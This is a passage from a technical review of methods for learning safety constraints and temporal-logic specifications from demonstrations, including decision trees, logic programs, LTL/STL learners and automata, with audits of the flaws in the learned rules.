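The pruned rule is much easier to read than six clauses and describes the obstacle well, but it is tied to the task. If the robot's next job is to take something to (0.05, 0.9), the original formula would stop it, because it forbids x < 0.1. The pruned rule applies only where x > 0.1, so it would let the robot drive straight up the left edge of the room, where no demonstrator ever went. That strip may be safe, but the training run provided no evidence about its safety, only that the strip was no use for reaching (0.9, 0.9).

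Pruning also removes protection against rare hazards. If a robot meets a danger once in 10,000 training steps, the clause that guards against it falls below the pruning threshold, however serious the danger is. An engineer who wants to reuse a rule should therefore start from the unpruned formula.

### The convexity claim

Baert and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect safe policies from this method. They take it from David Lindner and colleagues, who average a policy's features over its runs. If the cost is a weighted sum of the features and two demonstrated policies have average costs of 0.2 and 0.4, an even mixture of them has an average cost of 0.3. The mixture is therefore within the budget if both policies are. This means the safe averages form a *convex* set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points.

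The paper claims the same property for the tree, arguing that each box is convex and that unions preserve convexity, but a union of convex sets need not be convex. In the square room, the point (0.2, 0.2) lies in the lower box and (0.8, 0.8) in the right-hand box, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), lies in neither box and is in the area that the pruned rule forbids. Filling in the gap to make the set convex would be worse, because the set would then include part of the area that the experts drove around.

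The argument would fail even if the set of boxes were convex, because it is about averages and the boxes describe single moments. A robot that spends half its time at (0.65, 0.5) and half at (0.85, 0.5) has an average position of (0.75, 0.5), which is inside the right-hand box, even though it spends half its time in the forbidden area. A robot that divides its time between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) has an average position outside both boxes but may never have broken the rule. The thesis omits the claim that unions preserve convexity but keeps the statement that a policy is safe if its average features fall within the set.

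The method can still work without this guarantee, since it checks every step directly against the formula. But its safety then depends on how rarely the trained policy violates the formula, which only tests can establish, and on whether the boxes themselves are safe. A box that covers the recorded speeds and gaps between cars also contains the highest speed combined with the shortest gap, even if no driver ever combined them. Further splits may exclude that combination, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they will.

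### Simulated robots and the transfer of rules

The first experiments use two simulated robots, Point and Car. Point can turn and drive forwards or backwards, and Car has two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a place while avoiding hazards, and in Push, it has to push a box there. Four of the 20 features measure speed and acceleration, and the other 16 are readings from simulated distance sensors that point in different directions. A sensor's reading rises from 0 to 1 as a hazard gets closer, reaching 1 when the robot is in the hazard.

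The benchmark's true constraints are known, so Baert and colleagues could train an expert on them, learn rules from its runs and measure the true cost of agents trained on the learned rules. These agents came close to the expert's reward and cost in both tasks, averaged over 10 random seeds. An earlier method by the same group, which represents the cost with a neural network, did not produce a satisfactory policy.

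The true cost was still far from zero. It was 27.9 for the Point robot in the Goal task, so the learned rule did not always keep the robot out of the hazards. The Push task was too hard even for the expert, so its demonstrations were poor. Baert and colleagues also chose the tree depth for each environment based on the results. A deeper tree fits the demonstrations more tightly, which usually lowers the cost but can forbid harmless behaviour that the experts happened not to show. On a real task with unknown constraints, an engineer would have no true cost to guide this choice.

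One of the paper's arguments for learning constraints is that different robots and tasks often share them, so that engineers can learn them once and reuse them. The hazards in Goal and Push are of the same kind, so this should be a favourable case. These are some of the results:

| Rules learned from | Rules used for | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | Point, Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
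| Point, Push | Point, Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Car, Goal | Point, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point, Push | Point, Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point, Goal | Point, Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| Car, Goal | Car, Goal | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Point, Goal | Car, Goal | 4.9 | 35.1 |

When the Point robot used the Goal rules in the Push task, its cost rose from 26.2 to 54.5. When it used the Push rules in the Goal task, it incurred little cost, but its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5. Transfer between robots on the same task worked better. The Point robot earned most of its usual reward with the Car's rules, at about one and a half times its usual cost, but the Car earned only a third of its usual reward with the Point's rules.

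The rules seem to describe how a particular robot moves while it does a particular job. Rules that captured "keep out of the hazards" should have transferred, and these did not. This happens because the tree encloses everything the experts did and has no information about why they did it. Many rules fit the same demonstrations, and the tree returns one that stays close to them.

The published rule for the Point robot in the Goal task has 18 clauses after pruning, and a reader can spot some of its gaps. No clause mentions sensors 9 to 12, which cover a quarter of the robot's surroundings. The robot can therefore approach a hazard on that side without breaking the rule, unless a neighbouring sensor also detects it. Another clause forbids a reading above 1.0 on sensor 3, which cannot occur because the scale ends at 1. The learned threshold was probably slightly lower and was rounded up, but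 anyone who copies the printed rule will include a clause that has no effect.

### Auditing a motorway rule

The most realistic test uses human drivers. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, filmed German motorways from a drone at six sites near Cologne and extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles. Drivers could hardly notice the drone, so they behaved naturally. Each vehicle is in view for about 14 seconds, and the team recorded only between 8 am and 5 pm on sunny, windless days.

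Baert and colleagues converted these recordings into 3,000 driving scenarios. They learned a rule from the human drivers and trained agents to follow it, again with 10 seeds. Nobody knows the true constraints of motorway driving, so they measured how often the agents left the road or hit another vehicle. In their training curves, agents with the learned rule did both less often than agents trained with plain reinforcement learning or with a hand-designed reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. The agents with the learned rule also earned more reward.

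The paper prints the rule, so readers can check it for themselves. After pruning it has 15 clauses, eight of which are simple limits:

| The car is in violation if | In words |
|---|---|
| v_x < 20.67 or v_x > 47.47 | it drives slower than about 74 km/h or faster than about 171 km/h |
| v_y < −0.95 or v_y > 0.96 | it moves sideways at more than about 1 metre per second |
| p_rel4 < 18.83 | the car ahead in its lane is closer than 18.83 metres |
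| p_rel1 < 18.83 | the car behind in its lane is closer than 18.83 metres |
| d_left < 4.42 | it is less than 4.42 metres from the left edge of the road |
| d_right < 2.02 | it is less than 2.02 metres from the right edge of the road |

The speeds in kilometres per hour assume that the rule uses metres per second. The paper does not give the unit, but kilometres per hour would make no sense, since a limit of 47.47 km/h would put practically every driver on a motorway in violation. According to *Highway traffic data* (2019), an analysis of the same recordings, even the trucks drove at 80 km/h or more.

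The minimum speed is the most serious fault. A car that brakes for a queue at 4 metres per second squared violates the minimum for the last five seconds before it stops, and continues to violate it until the queue gets moving. If the car doesn't brake, it soon violates the clause about the gap ahead. The cost is 1 per step however many clauses the car violates, so it is the same for waiting at a safe distance behind a queue as for driving right up to the next bumper.

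The limit came from the recordings. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which searched the same recordings for scenarios to test automated lane-keeping at up to 60 km/h, notes that they contain mainly faster traffic and that recordings of traffic jams would have been more suitable. The tree may also have discarded any slow traffic in the data. If jams made up 0.5% of the recorded moments and the threshold for discarding an interval was 1%, they would be lost. Pruning also left the clause in place. It keeps any clause that the agent violates often enough, on the assumption that the agent gains something by violating it, but an agent that has not yet learned to drive may also go slowly through lack of skill.

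Other clauses have problems that are easy to miss on a first reading:

- The clause about the car behind puts the agent in violation when somebody else tailgates it. The agent can end the violation only by speeding up or changing lanes. The explanation in the original paper uses the symbol p_rel4 for both the car ahead and the car behind, which makes this clause harder to find. The thesis corrects the mistake.
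- No clause combines forward speed with the gap ahead. The rule can therefore accept a car that drives at 170 km/h about 19 metres behind another, a gap of 0.4 seconds. This is the dangerous corner of a box in a real rule.
- The two distances to the road's edges don't match. If the features measure from the middle of the car to the edge of its own carriageway, the 4.42 metres exclude the leftmost lane, because German motorway lanes are less than 4 metres wide. The paper describes these features only as the proximity to the road edges, so a reader can't tell whether the rule has this effect.

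The seven longer clauses concern lanes. Four of them apply when the car is between 4.65 and 7.38 metres from the right edge, roughly the second lane from the right. Together they put the car in violation whenever another vehicle is within about 136 metres, ahead or behind, in the lane to its left. On a busy three-lane road, a car in the middle lane would be constantly in violation. Perhaps many of the recorded cars in this position were on two-lane roads, where there is no lane further left for the sensor to detect a vehicle in.

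The last clause makes it a violation to stay in the right-hand lane if the lane to the left is empty for 345 metres ahead and 326 metres behind, and nobody follows within 220 metres in the car's own lane. Baert and colleagues noticed that this clause will make the agent move to the left, and they call it "debatable" whether this is desired behaviour. German law requires drivers to keep right. Baert and colleagues' explanation of the clause also leaves out the condition about the car behind in the same lane.

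Because the rule is readable, a reader with a calculator can find these faults in an afternoon, without running the agent. The test results did not reveal them. Collisions fell even though the rule penalises stopping for a queue, presumably because the test scenarios came from the same fast-moving traffic as the demonstrations. The audit also needed information missing from the formula, including the unit of speed, the meaning of each p_rel and the traffic conditions during filming.

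### Constraints as logic programs

Decision trees compare numbers with thresholds, but people usually explain traffic rules with concepts such as "road", "junction" and "red light". A rule that uses these concepts can apply on a map that was not in the training data. *Inductive logic programming* learns such rules by searching for a short logic program that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Baert, Leroux and Simoens used it to learn constraints in a 2023 article in the journal *Machine Learning*, which Baert also includes in the thesis.

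The method needs negative examples, and it gets them by modelling what an agent without constraints would do. The model gives each run a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the run's reward. Suppose it gives a traveller's routes A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but all ten demonstrators took B or C. Forbidding A raises the probabilities of B and C to 0.6 and 0.4. Each demonstration becomes twice as probable, so the full set of ten becomes 1,024 times as probable. The best candidate for a constraint is therefore the step that the unconstrained agent would take most often and that no demonstrator took.

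Each round of the method has four steps:

1. Compute the policy of an agent that knows only the constraints found so far. The reward is 1 for reaching a place where a demonstrator finished and 0 otherwise.
2. Find the combination of state and action that this policy visits most often among those absent from the demonstrations, and add it to the negative examples.
3. Run ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, to find rules that exclude all the negative examples and none of the demonstrated steps.
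4. Remove every action that the rules forbid, including in states that no negative example mentioned, and start again.

The benefit comes from the generalisation in steps 3 and 4. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the method learned a single rule:

```
:- V1 < V2; on(V1,V2).
```

The symbol `:-` means that the conditions after it must not all hold at once. The program numbers the disks from largest to smallest, so the rule forbids placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rule covers all disks and pegs, whereas a list of forbidden moves would need a separate entry for each arrangement.

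In a traffic simulator, the method learned 13 rules at a junction with traffic lights and seven at a junction where cars must give way to the right. Two of these rules are:

```
:- beforeJunction(west); go(east); tls1.
:- go(west).
```

The upper rule forbids a car just west of the junction from driving east while the traffic light is in state `tls1`. A reader has to know that `tls1` means red for that car. The lower rule forbids driving west anywhere. It is correct for the junction where the method learned it, because all the roads there were one-way, but on another map it would forbid every journey to the west. A traffic engineer would probably spot this at once.

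Baert checked the rules against 10,000 simulated runs. With few demonstrations, the rules forbade too much. For example, if the light was green in every demonstration, no demonstrator waited at a red one, so the program could learn a rule against being in front of a red light, when the real rule forbids driving through it. The learned rule also forbids running the light, so a test that counted only missed violations would not detect the error.

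At the junction with traffic lights, agents with the learned general rules never broke one during or after training, because the method removes forbidden actions from their options. An ordinary agent broke at least one rule with a probability of 0.32 during training and 0.036 afterwards. For agents that knew only the individual forbidden steps, the probabilities were 0.25 and 0.011. Agents with the general rules also needed fewer training episodes, but learning the rules took so long that the method saved no time overall.

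Transfer worked better than it did for the trees. On a map that combined both kinds of junction, an ordinary agent broke a rule with a probability of 0.22 during training. The probability was 0.018 with the traffic-light rules, 0.004 with the give-way rules, and 0 with both sets. After training, agents with either set committed no violations. The learned rules may not fully explain this result. An agent with only the give-way rules had no rule about red lights, but it could learn about them from the penalty of 10 that training imposed for every real violation.

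Someone also had to redefine the predicates for the new map. The thesis defines the squares just before the junction on its east and south sides as the same square, (7, 7), which is in a corner and isn't on any road. As a result, the red-light rule can never apply to cars from those two directions. This may be deliberate, if no traffic comes from there, or a typing error, and the rule itself looks the same in both cases.

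The method goes through every combination of state and action, which was possible because the junctions were on five-by-five grids. It assumes that actions have predictable results. An engineer must supply the background concepts by hand, and the demonstrations must not contain any violations.

In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) relaxed the last requirement and replaced the exhaustive search with neural networks. One network learns to compress and reconstruct the states that experts visit. States that a reward-seeking agent visits and this network reconstructs badly become negative examples. A second network, whose weights people can read as a formula, then learns to separate the negative examples from the expert states. In a simple navigation task, it produced the rule x < 10.9 and y > 7.6. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden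 areas (intersection divided by union) was 0.86.

The paper then tests the method with some of the experts replaced by agents that ignored the constraint and took the shorter route. The overlap was 0.81 with 10% of these agents, 0.67 with 20% and 0.40 with 30%, and the paper concludes that the method works with up to 20%. At 20%, the threshold for y moved from 7.6 to 4.4, so the rule forbade a good deal of harmless ground. At 30%, the threshold jumped to 13.8, and the rule allowed most of the area it was supposed to forbid. An engineer who does not know how many of the demonstrators ignored the constraint therefore cannot tell from the formula whether it forbids too much or too little.

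### Rules with exceptions

Removing forbidden actions altogether leaves no room for exceptions, which *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) tries to allow. It uses the same kind of loop, in which a reward-seeking agent proposes forbidden steps and a logic programming system generalises them, but it converts the resulting rules into penalties instead of prohibitions. Newer rules carry larger penalties than older ones.

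In their example, a simulated car has learned to stay on the road. It then gets a larger map with a pothole in the road, together with new demonstrations. Under an absolute rule the car is stuck, because it may not drive through the pothole and may not leave the road to get around it. With penalties, Symplex can add a new rule:

```
invalid(A) :- at(A,B,C), beforePothole(B,C,D), not(go(A,D)).
```

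The new rule requires a car in a square just before a pothole to go in direction D, which evidently leads around the hole. The old rule still penalises leaving the road. If that penalty were 2 and the penalty for ignoring the new rule were 5, the car would do best to accept the penalty of 2 and drive around the hole. It then returns to the road, where the old rule applies as before, without having been retrained from scratch.

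This flexibility makes the rules harder to audit. The clause about staying on the road still reads as if it had no exceptions, so it seems to contradict the new clause. A reader needs the penalties as well as the text to tell which clause takes priority. Ranking rules by age is also a questionable way to settle conflicts, since a minor rule learned today would outweigh a vital one learned last month. And a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. The other rule in the example forbids entering a junction on a red light, and few people would want a car to break it for a faster journey.

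Symplex also lets a person intervene while it is learning. Its logic programming component, ACUITY, shows the user each clause it proposes. The user can reject the clause and direct the search towards particular predicates, such as `beforePothole`, so that the exception becomes part of the rule's text. The user can instead pick an informative case from a larger collection of unlabelled examples and add it to the training data, which Deane and Ray call titration. In the pothole example, a user could do either as soon as the clause about staying on the road appears, but only if they think of potholes at that moment and somebody has already defined a predicate for them. Deane and Ray expect these interventions to speed up learning, but they report no measurements and no trial with users.

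## Temporal formulas and automata learned from traces

Decision trees over features and logic programs over actions evaluate one step at a time. They could learn the alarm rule only if somebody had already added a warning lamp to the robot's state. To learn the rule from the events themselves, a program must search among formulas or automata that classify whole traces. A neural network can be trained through many small adjustments to its weights, but a formula has no intermediate step between "always" and "eventually", and swapping one for the other can reverse the classification of many traces at once. The methods below differ mainly in how they search and in where they get examples of traces that the specification should reject.

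### The smallest formula that fits

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, start with two sets of traces and look for an LTL formula that is true of every accepted trace and false of every rejected one. A program can easily build such a formula by listing the first difference between each accepted and each rejected trace, but that formula only memorises the examples. Neider and Gavran therefore look for the smallest formula, measured by the number of distinct subformulas. For example, ¬m U r has four: m, ¬m, r and the whole formula.

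A satisfiability solver does the searching. This is a program that takes a formula without temporal operators and either finds values for its true-or-false variables that make it true, or proves that there are none. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a size n, starting with 1, and set up n numbered slots, one per subformula. Each slot can refer only to slots with lower numbers, and slot n holds the whole formula.
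2. Create variables for the label of each slot (a predicate or an operator) and for the slots it refers to. Require each slot to have exactly one label.
3. Create a variable for each slot at each step of each trace, which is true if the subformula holds there. Tie these variables to the labels. If slot 3 is "not slot 1", for instance, the two slots must have opposite values at every step.
4. Require slot n to be true at the first step of every accepted trace and false at the first step of every rejected one.
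5. Run the solver. If it finds values, read the formula off the labels. Otherwise, increase n by 1 and start again.

Suppose that an alarm has just sounded and the learner has recordings of the next three steps. The predicate m means that the robot moves and r means that somebody resets the system. There are two accepted and two rejected traces. The last two rows of the table are not in the data:

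| Trace after the alarm | Label | ¬m U r | ¬(m ∨ X m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| still, reset, moving | accepted | true | true |
| still, still, reset | accepted | true | true |
| moving, reset, still | rejected | false | false |
| still, moving, reset | rejected | false | false |
| still, still, moving | none | false | true |
| reset, moving, still | none | true | false |

With n = 1 the only candidates are m and r, and both are false at the first step of the accepted traces. With n = 2 the best candidate is ¬m, which wrongly accepts "still, moving, reset". No formula of size 3 works either. With n = 4 the solver can find ¬m U r. These are its values for the trace "still, moving, reset":

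| Slot | Subformula | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | false | true | false |
| 2 | r | false | false | true |
| 3 | ¬m | true | false | true |
| 4 | ¬m U r | false | false | true |

"Until" holds at a step if r holds there, or if ¬m holds there and "until" holds at the next step. Neither condition is met at step 2, so slot 4 is false there and therefore also at step 1. The formula correctly rejects the trace.

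But ¬(m ∨ X m), where X means "at the next step", also has size 4 and fits all four traces. It requires the robot to stand still for two steps and then lets it drive off, whether or not anybody has reset the system. Neider and Gavran's method does not rank one formula above the other, so the result depends on which one the solver finds. A user can ask the solver for other formulas of the same size, and should do so before relying on the result.

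Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 synthetic data sets built from patterns that engineers often use. It often timed out when the total length of the traces exceeded about 2,000 steps. Their second method runs the solver on small subsets of the traces and uses the resulting formulas as the tests in a decision tree. With subsets of three traces of each kind, it finished all 192 data sets, in 21 seconds on average. About 70% of its formulas were as small as the solver's, but some were four times as large. According to Neider and Roy, later methods became faster by enumerating formulas directly, in one case on graphics processors, usually without guaranteeing the smallest formula.

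### When the recordings contain errors

A search for a formula that fits every trace can fail because of a single faulty recording. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) allows the formula to misclassify some traces, which helps when someone has mislabeled a trace. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, deal with errors inside the traces, such as a sensor that misses a reset. They assume at most k of a trace's true-or-false readings are wrong and generate every version of the trace within that limit. The formula must correctly classify at least one version of each trace. A ten-step trace with three predicates has 31 versions for k = 1 but 31,931 for k = 4.

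Fahim and colleagues tested the method on ten corrupted data sets for which they knew the true formula, and none of the ten formulas it learned is equivalent to the true one. In four of the tests, the true rule for an air-conditioning system was

G ((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC),

which means that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of these tests the method returned G (AC → occupied), which allows the air conditioning to run only in occupied rooms. A controller that never switches it on satisfies the learned rule and leaves people in the heat.

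The paper argues that such formulas are closer to the intended behaviour than those from an older method, such as "it will be hot at the next step". They are, but the experimenters had supplied a hint that the formula must mention the air conditioning and the occupancy. They also let the formula fail on up to a quarter of the traces in these tests, which favours short formulas over correct ones. In two of the other tests, the true rule restricted what could happen before a certain event if that event occurred. The learned formula required the event to occur, much as "until" requires a reset that may never come.

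### Decision trees with temporal tests

These LTL methods require someone to fix the predicates in advance, including numbers such as "closer than 2 metres". STL methods can learn the numbers and the time intervals too. In *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic* (2016), Bombara, Vasile and colleagues grow a decision tree in which each node tests the whole trace. An engineer supplies templates, such as F[a, b] (x ≤ μ), which means "at some time between a and b, x is at most μ". At each node, the program searches for the template and the values of a, b and μ that best separate the accepted traces from the rejected ones. The search takes into account robustness, which measures how clearly each trace passes or fails the test, as well as the verdict. The program then splits the traces into those that pass and those that fail, and repeats the search on each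 group. *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees* (Bombara and Belta, 2021) extends the method to traces that arrive over time.

This procedure chooses the best test at each node without considering what comes later. Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, optimise the whole tree at once. One of their data sets contains simulated ships that approach a harbour from the open sea. Normal ships head straight for the harbour, while abnormal ones turn towards an island first. Each trace has 61 steps, and this is a typical tree:

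```
at some step from 13 to 59, y ≤ 23.168?
├─ yes: abnormal
└─ no:  at some step from 50 to 59, x ≥ 25.483?
        ├─ yes: abnormal
        └─ no:  normal
```

As with the speed rule, collecting the paths to a verdict turns the tree into a formula, and each "no" branch negates its test. Only one path leads to "normal", and it takes two "no" branches:

¬F[13, 59] (y ≤ 23.168) ∧ ¬F[50, 59] (x ≥ 25.483).

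"Not eventually" means the same as "always not", so this is equivalent to

G[13, 59] (y > 23.168) ∧ G[50, 59] (x < 25.483).

Liang and colleagues explain the second half as a requirement that normal ships eventually enter the harbour between steps 50 and 59. The formula is stricter and requires x to stay below 25.483 for the whole interval. A ship that crosses that line at step 54 is normal according to the explanation but abnormal according to the formula. The formula expresses this requirement with a negated "eventually", which is easy to misread. The method makes such negations common because Liang and colleagues halved the number of templates by removing all those that begin with "always", which a negated "eventually" can replace. This makes the search faster, but readers have to work out the negations.

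### Learning from demonstrations through a game

Demonstrations provide only traces to accept, and the smallest formula that accepts them all is "true", which accepts every other trace too. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) presents a method that searches for small formulas and automata that accept as few other traces as possible. Cho and colleagues' method, ILCL, instead generates traces to reject by training agents to pursue the task's reward.

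ILCL alternates between a genetic search and a reinforcement learner. The search looks for a formula that accepts every demonstration and rejects as many runs of the agents trained so far as possible. The learner then trains a new agent to earn as much reward as possible while obeying that formula. If the new agent earns high reward through behavior that the formula permits but the demonstrators avoided, its runs are added to those the next search tries to reject.

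The genetic search starts with simple formulas such as "eventually μ" and "μ₁ until μ₂". The ten measurements in the navigation tasks yield 860 of these, and the program uses a sample of them along with some larger, random formulas. The program swaps parts between formulas and replaces, removes or inserts operators, while an optimiser sets the thresholds. A formula's score is the share of the agents' runs that it rejects, minus a penalty for size. If the formula rejects any demonstration, that share counts as zero, so one demonstrator's mistake can rule out the correct formula.

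A temporal formula gives the reinforcement learner only one verdict per run and doesn't identify the step at fault. Cho and colleagues therefore divide the penalty for a violation evenly among all the steps of the run, then average over many runs, so that steps which occur mainly in bad runs get higher penalties. After four or five rounds of the game, ILCL returns the formula whose agent acts most like the demonstrators, which may not be the last one.

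Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks, using 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. The table shows results for one learned formula per task, in environments that differ from the training ones. Reward is reported as a fraction of the demonstrators' reward.

| Task | True rule | Reward | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | always avoid red areas; avoid blue ones until reaching green | 0.83 | 1.3% |
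| Navigation 2 | visit red, green and blue, in that order | 0.69 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | press on the surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0.97 | 0% |
| Peg in a shallow hole | keep the tilted peg against the hole, and against the gripper's jaw until it is fully in | 0.95 | 11.2% |

These percentages cover only runs that obeyed the learned formula, so they measure errors in the formula. In the peg task, agents broke the true rule in 63.3% of all runs in new environments, so most of those violations probably came from agents that disobeyed the learned formula. The violations were slight on average, and one bad step was enough to count the whole run as a violation.

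Of the five other methods in the comparison, three (ICRL, TCL and MTICL) learn a cost for individual states and actions, and two (Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL) learn to imitate the demonstrators at several levels of detail. In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, though its rate reached 32.5% in the first navigation task. In the new environments, the other methods broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except that Hier-AIRL did better at wiping, though it often got stuck at the starting point.

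Reading the formulas reveals faults that the averages hide. For the second navigation task, ILCL learned

(F blue U green) U red.

An "until" formula is true if its right-hand side is true at the first step, so a robot that starts in a red area satisfies this rule without ever visiting green or blue. The formula for the first navigation task has the same weakness. It puts the ban on red areas to the left of "until green", so a robot that starts in a green area is then allowed to drive through red ones. Such starts may have been rare in the demonstrations. Moving the ban outside the "until" would be a short correction.

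Cho and colleagues also tried the peg rule on a real robot arm. The simulated training holes were tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the real ones by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. The arm inserted the peg in all three while keeping the required contact. The formula transferred directly, but the arm spent four hours per hole learning a new policy that obeyed it. They present these trials as demonstrations and give no success rate.

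### Inferring rules from a demonstrator's detours

ILCL has to train an agent in every round. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson, 2022) instead assumes that the demonstrator obeys the rule nearly as efficiently as possible, for example by taking close to the shortest route the rule allows. If a much more efficient route was available, the rule must forbid it.

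Suppose a demonstrator takes 14 steps to reach a charger although an 8-step route exists. If demonstrators never take over 10% more steps than the shortest permitted route, that route has at least 14/1.1, or about 12.7, steps. The 8-step route must then break the rule, and the learner can add it to the rejected traces. If demonstrators may take up to twice as many steps as necessary, the shortest permitted route could have only seven steps, so the detour doesn't show that the 8-step route breaks the rule. Somebody has to choose this margin, and if it is too small, the learner will forbid a shorter route that the demonstrator avoided only out of habit.

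Neider and Roy describe how the method uses this idea to search for a formula. It encodes the costs and the formula's structure in a single optimisation problem, which favours formulas that describe the demonstrations tightly, and it uses counterexamples to guide the search. Unlike ILCL, it guarantees that the formula fits the demonstrations, and it finds such a formula if one exists.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

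A learner that can ask questions does not have to guess which traces to reject. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, learns an automaton by questioning a teacher who knows the rule. The learner can ask whether a trace is acceptable (a *membership query*) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an *equivalence query*). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher gives a trace on which it is wrong.

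A simplified version of the alarm rule has only three kinds of step: an alarm sounds and the robot stands still (*a*), somebody resets the system (*r*), or the robot moves while everything is quiet (*m*). L* records the answers to its membership queries in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a trace so far, and each column for a possible continuation.

The table starts with one column, for the empty continuation. The learner queries the empty trace, *a*, *r* and *m*. All four are acceptable, so the rows are identical, and the learner proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every trace as its first equivalence query. The teacher returns the counterexample *a m*, in which the robot moves after an alarm without a reset.

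The learner adds the counterexample and its beginning, *a*, to the main rows, and asks about their extensions. The empty trace and *a* still have the same entry, so they should lead to the same state. But the empty trace followed by *m* is acceptable, while *a* followed by *m* is not. To separate them, the learner adds a column for the continuation *m*:

| Trace so far | Acceptable now? | Acceptable after a further *m*? | State |
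|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes | Normal |
| *a* | yes | no | Halted |
| *a m* | no | no | Violated |
| *r* | yes | yes | Normal |
| *m* | yes | yes | Normal |
| *a a* | yes | no | Halted |
| *a r* | yes | yes | Normal |
| *a m* and any one step | no | no | Violated |

The table contains three different rows, which become the three states. The extensions provide the transitions. For example, *a r* has the same entries as the empty trace, so a reset leads from Halted back to Normal. The learner presents this automaton in the second equivalence query, and the teacher confirms it. This takes 17 membership queries and two equivalence queries in total.

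Most people could answer the 17 short questions. The equivalence queries are much harder, because answering one requires auditing a complete automaton. A teacher who had carelessly approved the first proposal would have ended up with a rule that permits everything. Engineers often replace the equivalence query with many tests, which can miss the one trace that would reveal an error.

### Demonstrations in place of the teacher

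*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, by Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, works without a teacher. It guesses the labels of traces by asking how well each guess would explain what the demonstrators did. One round has four steps:

1. Draw a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled traces so far. In the first round there are none.
2. Use a planner to calculate how a competent agent would behave if this automaton described its task.
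3. Find a point where the demonstrators' behaviour is surprising under that assumption. Choose a trace that branches off there, and reverse the automaton's verdict on it.
4. Add the trace with its new label to the collection and start again.

The planner uses a model of behaviour from *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), in which agents favour actions that make success more likely but otherwise behave as randomly as possible. The surprise of a demonstration is −ln p, where p is its probability under the model. DISS looks for an automaton with the lowest total of surprise and size. If a detour has a probability of 0.01 under one automaton and 0.5 under a larger one, the surprise falls from 4.6 to 0.7, so the larger automaton has the lower total if it adds less than 3.9 to the size.

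The labels are guesses and some will be wrong, so DISS sometimes keeps worse candidates and regularly returns to one of the best found so far. A teacher's answers in L* would not need these precautions. However, DISS tolerates demonstrations that do not satisfy the specification, which *L\*LM* (2024) points out can occur when the robot slips or has not finished. ILCL would have to discard the correct formula in such a case. *L\*LM* combines both approaches, using answers from natural-language sources in place of the teacher's and demonstrations to settle ambiguities.

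In the test of DISS, a robot had to avoid lava, reach a charger, and dry itself before charging if it had stepped in water. It moved on an eight-by-eight grid, where wind pushed it downwards with a probability of 1/32 at each move. In one demonstration it went directly to the charger. In the other it slipped into the water and detoured to a drying tile before continuing towards the charger. This detour would be surprising if the task were only to avoid lava and charge, so DISS labels the direct route from the water to the charger as a failure.

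There were two versions of the test. In the first, DISS received both demonstrations in full and had to learn the whole task. Within about 15 rounds it had learned that lava means failure, and it also learned the drying rule. In the second, it received only the unfinished demonstration with the slip, but it already knew the rules about lava and charging. There it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. The comparison methods were a search through automata in order of size and a variant of DISS that chose the branching points at random:

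| | DISS | Random branching | Search by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations, whole task | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One unfinished demonstration, drying rule only | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

DISS also found more probable automata than the other two methods. But the experimenters had made the search easier by deleting blank tiles from the traces and merging repeated colours, which favours automata that do no counting. The learned automata differed from the true one in what they allowed after the robot had visited a certain kind of tile. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead, and within that horizon the demonstrations fitted the learned and true automata equally well.

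### What reward machines add

An automaton accepts or rejects a trace. A *reward machine* is an automaton that also gives a reward at each transition. For the alarm rule, a designer could attach a reward of 1 to every delivery made in Normal and −10 to every transition into Violated. The agent then gets feedback at the step where the delivery or violation happens, and the machine's state records the history that the reward depends on. The structure also speeds up learning, because the program can take a single recorded move, work out what reward it would have produced in each of the machine's other states, and train on all of those results.

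Researchers can also learn reward machines from traces. Fahim and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues that does so for agents with only partial information about their surroundings. The machine's states record what the agent has seen but can no longer observe. As in Symplex, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

### Formulas and automata compared

Neider and Gavran note that automata can express more than LTL. For example, a robot might be required to report its position at every second step and allowed to report it at the others. A three-state automaton can check this by alternating between "report due" and "report optional", and moving to a third state if a required report is missing. No LTL formula can express the rule, because LTL cannot track whether a step is odd or even. Such rules are unusual in safety work, but if one arises, a learner restricted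 to LTL would return a different rule without warning.

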